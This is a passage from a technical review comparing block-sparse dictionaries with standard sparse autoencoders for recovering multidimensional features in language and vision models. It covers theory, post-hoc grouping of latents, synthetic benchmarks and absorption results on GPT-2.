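A more direct approach is to give the dictionary blocks of several sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this with a mix of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but training failed to match features to blocks of the right size. Larger blocks have larger norms on average, so $\Pi_k$ selected them too often. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favored the one-dimensional blocks instead. They calculated that a correct assignment would have a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but gradient descent didn't reach it because moving a feature out of the block where it had settled would have raised the loss for a long time.

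### Why the ReLU has to go

Unlike a standard SAE, these four designs don't apply a ReLU to their codes. In the worked example, a ReLU would change the hue code $(-1.00, 1.73)$ to $(0, 1.73)$, moving the hue from 120 to 90 degrees. Without negative coefficients, a block can reach only a cone, which is a quarter of the plane for two perpendicular atoms and an eighth of three-dimensional space for three. Points on the circle outside the cone would need other blocks, which would bring back fragmentation.

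*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, an article by Fel, Kowal and Byun about the same project, reports that removing the ReLU mattered in every variant they built. The paper gives less direct evidence. Fel and colleagues modified SMixAE, another dictionary with multidimensional units, and raised its recovery of artificial manifolds from about 0.71 to 0.85. They removed its rectifier (a close relative of ReLU) but also changed its selection rule, so the improvement can't be credited to signed codes alone, and the experiment supports them less strongly than the geometric argument does.

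Signed codes also help with single directions. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that a non-negative SAE needs two latents for an axis such as positive versus negative sentiment, or it loses one side. It instead keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values and their signs, which is equivalent to $\Pi_k$ with blocks of size one. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the fixed $k$ with learned positive and negative thresholds for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

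A drawback of allowing negative values is that a single latent can represent two unrelated features if they point in opposite directions. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes stored features this way. A standard SAE would have to give them separate latents. Larger blocks can mix more features, since the loss doesn't require all the coordinates of a block to belong to one feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw cases where one three-dimensional block represented as many as three separate straight features.

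### How to read a block

The axes inside a block are arbitrary because, for any rotation $Q$,

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|Q z_g\|_2 = \|z_g\|_2.$$

Rotating the atoms and the code together therefore changes neither the block's contribution nor its norm. Selection and reconstruction stay the same, as does the loss in all three block-sparse featurizers, so training doesn't favor one set of axes over another. If the axes of the hue block turn by 30 degrees, the code $(-1.00, 1.73)$ becomes $(0, 2.00)$, even though the patch hasn't changed. This means that two training runs can be compared directly by their subspaces but not by their coordinates.

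In practice, SASA departs slightly from this symmetry because its training fixes the length of every atom and revives inactive coordinates one at a time. Both steps depend on the axes, but neither gives an axis a meaning.

The norm indicates whether a feature is present, and the principal components indicate its position in the subspace. Neither depends on the choice of axes. Fel and colleagues compute the components from the contributions $m_g = D_g z_g$ instead of the codes $z_g$, which also removes the distortion that arises in a vanilla block when its atoms differ in length or are not orthogonal.

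Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a block in the vision model DINOv3 that fires on arches in both viaducts and churches. Its norm marks the patches that contain an arch, and the position inside the block changes smoothly from the bottom of the arch to the top. In a SASA block that Dalili and Mahdavi found in GPT-2, position mainly distinguishes kinds of time expression rather than points on a smooth scale. Days, months, years and seasons each occupy their own region.

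The norm measures a feature's presence well when the feature is a circle centered on the origin, because every point on the circle is equally far from zero. If the feature fills a flat disk centered on the origin, a point near the middle has almost no norm, so the feature looks absent and the selection rule is likely to drop it.

Principal components rank directions by how much the contributions vary, which may not match any distinction a person would make. On an evenly covered circle, the contributions vary equally in every direction, so the principal axes are arbitrary. Only the angles between points carry information, and someone has to look at the inputs to learn that one part of the circle corresponds to red. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not automatically provide interpretable coordinates, and that their own interpretations often rely on manual inspection.

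### Other structures inside and between blocks

In some designs, a latent has its own subspace but the position in it is not free. The hierarchical SAE of Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, follows earlier evidence that language models represent a category such as "dog" in two parts. One direction indicates that the category is present, and a small subspace contains a point for each breed. The reconstruction is

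$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in S} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(P_j x) \Big),$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ most active parent latents and $d_j$ is the direction of parent $j$. The matrix $P_j$ reduces the activation to four or eight dimensions, a small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents encodes the result, and $U_j$ maps its output back to the full space. Only one child can be active per parent. "Corgi" is then the sum of the "dog" direction and a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

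The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction and 0.1 times the error of a reconstruction from the parents alone. Muchane and colleagues added the second term so that parents would have a meaning of their own instead of only choosing which children to run. Smaller terms encourage sparsity and discourage redundant parents.

This design picks one of a fixed number of directions, whereas a block-sparse featurizer lets the code take any position in its subspace. Fixed directions suit breeds of dog, and they would also suit weekdays if those are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue. A continuous feature such as hue would still be split across several directions, although these could all share one parent.

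*Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar hierarchy without the small subspace. Each parent's sub-encoder takes the whole activation as input, and the number of children that may be active is adjustable. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a subspace only in its analysis, where principal components of GPT-2 activations reveal a plane that separates the children of one parent. Child latents often pointed toward their own clusters in this plane, but some pointed the opposite way, particularly where children overlapped or the plane separated them poorly.

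Jerpelea and Ananthram also extended blocks to crosscoders, dictionaries that encode the activations of two models into one shared code. Their version adds the two encoders' outputs, selects blocks by the joint norm, and decodes each model's activation with that model's own atoms. Blocks caused a new problem here, because one block could represent a feature found only in the first model along some of its dimensions and an unrelated feature of the second model along the rest. A single shared latent can hardly do this, since both decoders would receive the same number and the two features would have to vary together. Reserving some blocks for each model made such collisions much rarer on artificial data.

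## What can be proved about blocks and single directions?

The case for blocks rests on two claims, that standard SAEs fragment multidimensional features and that block dictionaries keep them whole. Dalili and Mahdavi proved versions of both. Most of their results concern one feature occurring alone, but real activations are sums of many features.

### How many directions a feature needs

Consider a feature with span dimension $d$ whose points all lie at distance $r$ from the origin. A dictionary may use at most $k$ atoms for each point, with positive or negative coefficients, and must come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of every point. If $k \ge d$, then $d$ atoms are enough, because they can form a basis of the subspace. If $k < d$, the required number of atoms $N$ satisfies

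$$N \ge C \left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

For a circle, $d = 2$. With $k = 1$, the dictionary approximates each point by a point on one line. A point at an angle $\alpha$ from the line is $r \sin\alpha$ away from it, so an error of 5% of the radius allows angles up to 2.87 degrees. Each line crosses the circle at two points and covers 2.87 degrees on either side of each, or about 11.5 degrees in total, so covering the circle takes 32 lines. At an error of 2.5%, it takes 63. A standard SAE also needs 63 atoms at 5%, because its latents are non-negative and each atom covers the circle around only one of the two crossing points. If two signed atoms can be active at once, two atoms are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly.

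The general proof compares volumes. The points within $\varepsilon$ of the span of $k$ atoms form a band that covers at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/r)^{d-k}$ of the sphere. The atoms can be chosen in at most about $N^k$ ways, so the bands can cover the sphere only if $N^k (\varepsilon/r)^{d-k}$ exceeds some constant. Taking the $k$-th root gives the lower bound on $N$. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one atom may fire, by 4 if two may, and by only 1.15 if five may.

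The proof assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle meets this assumption, but a curve that winds through many dimensions, such as the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, does not. With one atom per point, the number of lines needed for a curve of fixed length grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve spans. The steep growth therefore applies only to features that vary in many independent ways.

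The bound also depends on how many atoms the dictionary can use for one feature. An SAE with 120 active latents could easily use two or three of them for a circle, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will fragment the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to noisy sums of features, but only when $k$, which now counts all atoms active on the input, is smaller than the dimension of the one feature. Most language-model SAEs have far too many active latents to meet that condition.

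Their experiment on artificial activations is more informative about this case. When they cut a TopK SAE from 64 active latents to 32, the number of atoms that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature rose from 31.8 to 646.8. The number stayed near 8 for four-dimensional features. The smaller budget thus fragmented the larger features first, as the bound would suggest, although reconstruction also worsened.

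### Why an L1 penalty favors extra directions

Even when a basis can reconstruct a feature perfectly, training may favor a larger set of atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi showed this for the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

assuming that every input receives the best possible code and that the feature's points spread evenly over the whole sphere. Let the atoms $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be an orthonormal basis of the feature's subspace, and let $x_j$ be the coordinate of $x$ along $v_j$. The penalty shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda$. If all coordinates are larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value, the reconstruction leaves the residual

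$$e = \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{sign}(x_j)\, v_j.$$

Now add a unit-length atom $a = \sum_j c_j v_j$. Switching it on lowers the loss whenever $|a^\top e| > \lambda$. For points whose coordinates have the same signs as those of $a$,

$$a^\top e = \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |c_j|.$$

The sum on the right is greater than 1 for every unit vector except the basis atoms and their negatives. Adding any other direction in the subspace to the dictionary therefore lowers the average loss, even though it doesn't enlarge the span. The proof requires $\lambda < r/\sqrt{d}$ so that some points keep all their coordinates active despite the penalty.

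For example, the point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 can be coded with two perpendicular atoms along the axes. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, the best such code is about $(0.51, 0.51)$, the residual is $(0.2, 0.2)$, and the loss is 0.243. An atom pointing at 45 degrees can represent the same point with a single coefficient of 0.8 and a loss of 0.180, because both the error and the penalty are smaller.

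A related theorem keeps the number of atoms fixed. If a dictionary consists of a basis and exact copies of its atoms, rotating one copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, so the dictionary is not a local minimum. But the proof assumes that the data contain only one feature, which leaves the spare atoms nothing else to represent. In a real SAE, they might reduce the loss more by representing another feature.

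The result also doesn't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty. If $k \ge d$ and the codes may be negative, a basis reconstructs a single feature with zero loss, so extra atoms can't reduce it further. For sums of features, Fel and colleagues argue informally that a small $k$ can still favor many local atoms, because each uses only one active latent.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that a standard dictionary can, in principle, avoid fragmentation. Suppose $d$ of its atoms span the subspace that contains a manifold, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has a dot product below $1/(2d-1)$ in absolute value. If the reconstruction error is also small, an ideal sparse decoder represents the whole manifold with those $d$ atoms. This doesn't contradict the L1 result, because Bhalla and colleagues take the dictionary as given. For a circle, the limit is $1/3$, but the 45-degree atom has a dot product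 of 0.71 with each axis. Adding any other direction in the subspace to an orthonormal basis also breaks the condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover dictionaries with the extra atoms that lower the L1 loss.

### A prior that counts active blocks

Fel and colleagues derived block sparsity from assumptions about how activations arise. They suppose that

$$x = \sum_g D_g z_g + \text{noise},$$

where the blocks $D_g$ are known and have orthonormal atoms, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Each block is inactive with probability $1-q$. Otherwise, its code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a $b$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, after the spike of probability at zero and the flat slab around it.

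The most probable code minimizes the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood. An inactive block contributes $-\log(1-q)$ to this quantity, and an active one contributes $-\log q + \log V$. Switching a block on therefore adds $\log\big(\tfrac{1-q}{q}V\big)$, whatever its coordinates are. The noise contributes $\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ gives

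$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Big(\frac{1-q}{q}\, V\Big).$$

For example, with $b = 2$, $R = 2$, $q = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is about 0.36, and a feature occurring alone would switch its block on only if its strength exceeded about 0.84.

Other slabs give related penalties. A Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared norm of each active block, and a Laplace distribution on the block norm leads to the group lasso.

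The exact value of $\lambda$ has little meaning, because the derivation compares a probability at zero with a probability density elsewhere. Measuring activations in smaller units makes $V$ larger and changes which blocks switch on, even though the data are the same. This problem doesn't affect the form of the penalty. However, the derivation assumes that features occupy blocks, so it can't show that a network's features do. Its slab also fills the whole ball, so it treats a circle and a disk alike. The derivation therefore justifies selecting subspaces but doesn't address recovering the shapes inside them.

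### When one block recovers a feature

SASA's recovery theorem concerns what the best dictionary looks like, and it depends on SASA's rank penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi again assume a single feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions. Blocks have at least $d$ atoms, one block fires per input, and $0 < \lambda_{\text{dim}} < r^2/d$. Every dictionary with the lowest possible loss then uses the same block for almost every point. The reconstruction map of that block is

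$$D_g E_g = \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{dim}}\, d}{2r^2}\Big) P,$$

where $P$ projects onto the feature's subspace. The block recovers the subspace exactly, with the same slight shrinkage as in the earlier circle example.

Splitting is worse because the penalty on a block is the same however rarely the block fires. For a circle of radius 2 with $\lambda_{\text{dim}} = 0.2$, a single block reaches a loss of 0.39. Two blocks could instead split the circle, with one handling the points within 45 degrees of the horizontal axis, on either side of the origin, and the other handling the rest. Each block would still need both dimensions, so the total penalty would nearly double and the loss would rise to about 0.73. A vanilla block-sparse featurizer has no such penalty, so two blocks covering the same plane could split the circle without raising the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why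 those featurizers would keep a feature in one block.

It also describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach, and it leaves out SASA's practice of fixing every atom's length.

Dalili and Mahdavi further argue that learning a subspace could take less data than learning many separate directions. For activations with $n$ entries, they prove that principal component analysis estimates the feature's subspace to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, from

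$$T \ge 128\, d^2 \log\Big(\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big) \frac{r^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For comparison, they take a fixed dictionary of $N$ lines that assigns each sample to the nearest line. For every line to receive at least one sample with the same probability, it needs

$$T \ge (N-1)\log\Big(\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}\Big).$$

For a circle, these formulas seem to favor the fragmented dictionary. With $n = 4{,}096$, an error of 5% of the radius and $\delta = 0.05$, the first formula gives about 2.5 million samples for the subspace, and the second gives only about 200 to reach all 32 lines. For a feature that fills a sphere in six dimensions, the formulas instead favor the subspace, with about 22 million samples compared with at least 180 million for the lines.

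The first formula greatly overstates how many samples its setting requires, though. The samples contain no noise and no other features, so any two points of the circle that are not on the same line through the origin determine its plane exactly. A subspace is always easier to learn in that setting, but real activations have both noise and other features. The second formula only counts the samples needed to reach every atom once, and learning an atom would take more.

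The amount of data matters because it largely determines how long training takes. Producing Mistral-7B's activations for a million tokens took Dalili and Mahdavi about 25 times as long as running SASA's forward and backward passes on those activations. Their GPT-2 comparison doesn't test whether blocks need less data, because they trained SASA and the standard SAEs on the same 300 million tokens.

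### Finding several active blocks at once

With several features active, the encoder also has to work out which blocks produced the sum. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, gave a condition under which this is possible when the dictionary is known and there is no noise. They define the block coherence of a dictionary with blocks of width $b$ as

$$\mu_B = \max_{g \ne h} \frac{1}{b}\, \|D_g^\top D_h\|_2,$$

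where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value. If the atoms within each block are orthonormal, $\mu = b\mu_B$ is the largest cosine between a direction in one block and a direction in another. Block orthogonal matching pursuit then recovers every sum of $k$ blocks exactly if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

Minimizing the sum of block norms works under the same condition. Blocks whose atoms are not perpendicular need a stricter one.

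Knowing the blocks can considerably increase the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. If the blocks are two atoms wide and $\mu = 0.1$, the condition guarantees recovery of five active blocks, or ten atoms. If the largest dot product between individual atoms is also 0.1, the corresponding condition for single atoms guarantees recovery of only five atoms, enough for two full blocks.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example with hue, brightness and texture, $\mu$ is 0.8, so the condition guarantees recovery of only one block, yet matching pursuit correctly found both hue and brightness.

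For dictionaries of realistic size, the condition is hard to meet. However one arranges $G$ orthonormal blocks of width $b$ in $n$ dimensions, with $Gb > n$, the overlap is at least

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{Gb - n}{n(G-1)}}.$$

For 4,096 blocks of six atoms in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this is 0.087, so the condition can guarantee at most six active blocks, while SASA uses 20. The Mistral-7B version has 4,096 blocks of eight atoms in 4,096 dimensions, which raises the limit to 12. SASA uses about ten blocks there, but the condition would hold only if the blocks were spread almost as evenly as possible.

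Other guarantees allow many more active features, but they require the dictionary to satisfy restricted isometry, which is NP-hard to check in general. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against assuming that a trained network satisfies such conditions. Its example is three directions spaced evenly around a plane, which sum to zero. The activation is therefore the same when all three features are present at equal strength as when none is, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

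These guarantees also assume a method that solves for each input's code, whereas an SAE encoder computes the code in one pass. The convergence proof of Theodosis and colleagues does cover a learned one-pass encoder that receives sums of blocks. It needs a threshold high enough to reject interference from active blocks but low enough to keep the weakest active block. Even if the dictionary is already correct, this requires

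$$k < \frac{B_{\min}}{2\mu B_{\max}},$$

where $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest norms of an active block. Matching pursuit avoids this dependence on strength by subtracting strong features first. With $\mu = 0.087$, the one-pass condition allows five active blocks of equal strength, and it fails completely if strengths vary tenfold.

The proof assumes tied weights, a start near the true dictionary, and unlimited data. It covers none of the four newer block designs, because only the Grassmannian featurizer ties its weights, and that design keeps a fixed number of blocks instead of applying a threshold.

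## Is it better to train with blocks or to group ordinary latents afterwards?

The atoms of a block dictionary are trained in groups. In post-hoc grouping, researchers instead take a standard SAE that is already trained and work out which of its latents belong to the same feature. This can work because a fragmented SAE that reconstructs well still contains the shape of each feature, spread over many latents. Comparing the two strategies requires activations whose true features are known, so the most direct evidence comes from artificial data.

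### Grouping atoms by direction

Engels and colleagues used post-hoc grouping in 2024 to find the weekday circle. They expected an SAE to fragment a circle into many atoms, and atoms crowded into one plane tend to point in similar directions. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of atoms and link the pairs above a threshold. Each connected set of atoms is a cluster. (They also used spectral clustering, which divides such a network into a chosen number of groups.)
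2. Run the SAE on many activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and decode. Skip activations on which no latent in the cluster fires.
3. Plot these partial reconstructions along pairs of principal components and look for a shape.

Two scores can replace the visual inspection. The first is the mutual information between the two plotted coordinates, measured at the rotation where it is lowest. A value near zero means the plane splits into two independent features. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a single line, which is high if the plane mixes features that are never active together. Engels and colleagues combined the scores to rank 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, and the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

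The clustering also found a plane that Mistral 7B uses. Engels and colleagues changed the day in this plane at layer 8 and measured the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, where a negative number means that the model preferred the new answer. The average was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the weekday prompts. At layer 6, the plane from the SAE still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had practically no effect (0.03).

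Engels and colleagues found few interpretable clusters and could not tell whether such features are rare or their clustering method was too weak. Later work gives some reason to think the method was too weak.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In global capture, a small, fixed group of atoms spans the manifold's subspace, and the same group reconstructs every point.
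- In shattering, the purest form of local tiling, each atom covers its own region and rarely fires together with the others.
- In dilution, several atoms fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The sets overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

To see which happens in practice, they trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each known manifold, they added the most useful atoms one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance those atoms reconstructed. The reconstructed variance leveled off only when the number of atoms was well above the span dimension, which indicates dilution. Under global capture, it would have leveled off at the span dimension.

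Some latents for years, for example, fire every ten years and indicate the last digit, while others indicate the decade. A year such as 1987 therefore needs both kinds, and neither kind alone reveals that the years lie on a helix. In the simpler case of temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the company where most of the same researchers work, describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

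Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another. The atoms of different SAEs matched poorly, but their codes agreed closely on the points of any given manifold. This means that different SAEs divide a manifold differently but preserve much the same shape, which is encouraging for grouping latents after training.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

Similar directions are an unreliable sign that atoms belong together. If an SAE captures a circle with two perpendicular atoms, their cosine similarity is zero, the same as for many unrelated pairs. Nothing else about their directions links them, since any two atoms span a plane. Clustering by similarity can also fail when atoms tile the circle. Seven evenly spaced atoms have a similarity of only 0.62 with their nearest neighbors, so a threshold of 0.7 would put each in its own cluster.

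Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by their firing patterns. Simple counts of how often two latents fire together are misleading, because a latent that fires on nearly everything coincides with all the others. Two latents may also coincide only because both depend on a third. To separate these effects, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if not, the model gives a firing pattern $s$ the probability

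$$p(s) \propto \prod_i e^{h_i s_i} \prod_{i<j} e^{J_{ij} s_i s_j}.$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the dependence between latents $i$ and $j$ given the states of all the others, and is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent.

With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}\; p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{only first}}\; p_{\text{only second}}}.$$

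Suppose two latents each fire on 2% of tokens. If they are independent, they fire together on 0.04% of tokens and $J = 0$. If they fire together on 1% of tokens, as two atoms that jointly span a plane might, $J$ is about 1.1. If they fire together on only 0.001%, as two atoms covering different parts of a circle might, $J$ is about −0.9. A strongly positive or strongly negative $J$ can therefore mean that two latents share a manifold.

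The full method works as follows:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record only whether each latent fired.
2. Fit the couplings and fields. The exact likelihood would require a sum over every possible firing pattern, so Bhalla and colleagues instead maximize how well the model predicts each latent from all the others.
3. Apply Louvain clustering, a standard method for finding tightly connected groups in a network, to the absolute values of the couplings.
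4. Apply principal component analysis to each group's codes, and keep the group if the variance drops sharply after a few components.

Global capture produces mostly positive couplings within a group, and shattering produces mostly negative ones. Dilution produces a mixture, so its groups are harder to separate and the last step matters more. This is a serious weakness because Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama.

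The couplings were compared with four other similarity measures on colors, weekdays and temperatures, with three latents for each. The couplings separated the three manifolds well, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not. However, the test used only nine latents, and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, also worked well.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to a Llama SAE with 32,768 latents, without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias. It also found an unanticipated group representing the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call post-hoc analysis "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to several things, which blurs the firing statistics.

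### A benchmark with known features

Bhalla and colleagues developed their method on artificial activations containing 48 manifolds. Fel and colleagues extended this into a benchmark of 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are straight line segments, and half are curved or flat shapes such as circles, disks, spheres, tori and helices. Each feature lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of one to three dimensions. The dimensions of these subspaces add up to about 240, nearly twice the 128 available, so the features are in superposition.

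Each sample is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen features, with no noise. All features have the same average size, so none dominates the reconstruction error. After training a dictionary on 300,000 samples, Fel and colleagues find the block whose firing best predicts when a given feature is present. They then measure how much of the variance in that feature's contribution this block alone explains.

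In the test from the opening section, the three block designs scored 0.93 to 0.97, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The blocks came close to the best possible result, since a method that is given the active subspaces and only has to fit the coordinates reached 0.99. But the test did not group the SAE's latents, and they need grouping to compete with whole blocks.

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the two approaches by training a Grassmannian block dictionary and an SAE with equal numbers of parameters on their own version of the benchmark. The dictionary could use four blocks of three atoms per sample, and the SAE could use 12 latents. They then grouped the SAE's latents with two methods based on firing statistics, ValuePCA and partial correlation. Partial correlation measures how two latents vary together after removing what the remaining latents predict. They repeated the test on data in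 which some features tend to occur together.

| Dictionary | Independent features | Co-occurring features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On independent features, grouping closed 59% to 71% of the gap between ungrouped atoms and blocks. Grouping did worse when features occurred together, because latents from two such features also fire together and a grouping method may merge them. Partial correlation declined less than ValuePCA, probably because it discounts indirect links. The blocks did no worse, because their training depends on reconstruction and doesn't use firing statistics to group atoms.

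Features often co-occur in real text and images, so the right-hand column is more relevant. The comparison doesn't include the Ising method, which might do better. Like partial correlation, it removes indirect links. But it could not avoid the problem completely, because if two features really depend on each other, some couplings between their latents must remain.

### Why the two papers report different scores

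Fel and colleagues' blocks scored at least 0.93, while Jerpelea and Ananthram's scored 0.77. Block design may explain part of the gap, since Jerpelea and Ananthram used only Grassmannian blocks. Chang and Krutsylo (2026) chose vanilla blocks over Grassmannian and group lasso blocks for their image dictionary in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, and cite the recovery of artificial features as one reason.

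The design can't be the whole explanation, because Fel and colleagues also got at least 0.93 with Grassmannian blocks. They tried many combinations of block size, number of blocks and number of active blocks, and reported each design at its best setting. Jerpelea and Ananthram's comparison used one setting, 256 blocks of three atoms with four active, and left out the learned scale $\gamma$. Some of their features split across two blocks, and the score counts only one of those blocks.

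The two SAE scores, 0.53 and 0.36, measure different things. Fel and colleagues score the SAE on its best-fitting atoms, using as many as the feature's span has dimensions, for example two for a circle and three for a sphere. Jerpelea and Ananthram's score of 0.36 appears to use only one atom per feature. A single atom can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle and a third of the variance of a sphere, even if the SAE captures both perfectly.

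Whether latents can be negative may also matter. Fel and colleagues' SAE allows negative latents, but Jerpelea and Ananthram do not specify whether theirs does. The benchmark's straight segments extend equally far on both sides of zero, so one non-negative latent could explain only half of a segment's variance.

Fel and colleagues' scoring is generous in using the true features to choose the atoms, but it penalizes a diluted manifold, which is spread over more atoms than its span dimension. A group found afterwards can include the extra atoms, which may be why grouping reached 0.65 in one paper while the SAE reached only 0.53 in the other. The 0.53 is therefore a poor estimate of what an SAE can achieve with grouping. Jerpelea and Ananthram's table gives a fairer comparison, in which blocks have a smaller but still clear advantage.

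### The case for grouping

The benchmark favors blocks because it generates activations as sums of points from separate low-dimensional subspaces, which is exactly the structure a block dictionary is designed to represent. Designs based on other assumptions do worse, such as a mixture of factor analyzers, which scored 0.38. Jerpelea and Ananthram also matched the block size to the largest feature and the number of active blocks to the number of active features, and they describe the result as the perfect setting for blocks. The scores are evidence that training can usually find such a structure where it exists, but not that real activations have it.

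On a real network, nobody knows the right block size in advance. Grouping latents after training avoids this choice, because the size of each group can be chosen from the data. It also works with existing SAEs, so it doesn't require training a new dictionary. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, sorted the atoms of a public Gemma-2-9B SAE with 16,384 latents into groups, each lying close to its own low-dimensional subspace. Atoms that point in very different directions can end up in the same group, provided the group has more atoms than its subspace has dimensions.

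Levinson looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, in which each corner represents one possible state of the text and a point inside represents a mixture of states. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 latents each seemed to have such a shape, but three groups of randomly chosen latents passed the same geometric screening. Latents that merely cover different regions of a shared subspace can look like a triangle even if positions between the corners mean nothing.

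Levinson therefore tested whether position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the random groups did. A plausible plot is weak evidence, so any grouping method needs a check of this kind.

Jerpelea and Ananthram used correlations and Ising-style couplings to try to recover manifolds from SAEs trained on real vision models, but report little success. Goodfire also doubts that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient approach. Fel and colleagues' block designs came from Goodfire two months after the Ising method.

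For a model that already has a good SAE, grouping its latents is still a way to look for curved features with little extra compute. For a new dictionary, the benchmark results support training with blocks, especially where features tend to occur together. However, Bhalla and colleagues did not compare their Llama groups with a trained block dictionary. Whether the advantage carries over to real activations depends on how well they fit the block model.

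## What do block dictionaries gain and lose on real networks?

Nobody has a list of a trained network's true features, so tests on real activations rely on indirect measures. The main evidence comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who tested their block dictionary SASA on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and from Fel and colleagues, who studied vision models.

### Absorption and concept families in GPT-2

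Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three standard SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using three random seeds. The standard SAEs were a TopK SAE, a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Every dictionary had 24,576 atoms and 120 active coordinates per token, which SASA grouped into 20 active blocks of six. The match was close but not exact, since only SASA had normalized inputs and a learning-rate warm-up.

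| Measure | Best standard SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, full (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Family absorption, full (lower is better) | 25.0% | 10.9% |
| Family absorption, mean (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Member prediction (higher is better) | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Loss recovered (higher is better) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
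| Automated explanation (higher is better) | 88.4% | 83.2% |

For each letter, the first-letter test finds a few main latents that best predict whether a word begins with it. A linear probe separately finds the activation direction that indicates the letter. A word counts as fully absorbed if none of the main latents fire and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. The mean score also includes partial cases, in which the main latents fire too weakly and other latents compensate.

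The full absorption score probably makes SASA look better than it is. For this test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA coordinate separately, although all six coordinates of an active block are normally nonzero. A main coordinate can therefore rarely be zero while another in its block takes over, even if the letter's representation is very scattered. The mean score, unlike the full score, doesn't require the main coordinate to be zero, and SASA's lead on it is less consistent. With 60 active coordinates, BatchTopK had 9.1% mean absorption and SASA had 10.7%. With 120, the TopK SAE did slightly better than SASA when the dictionaries were half or twice as large.

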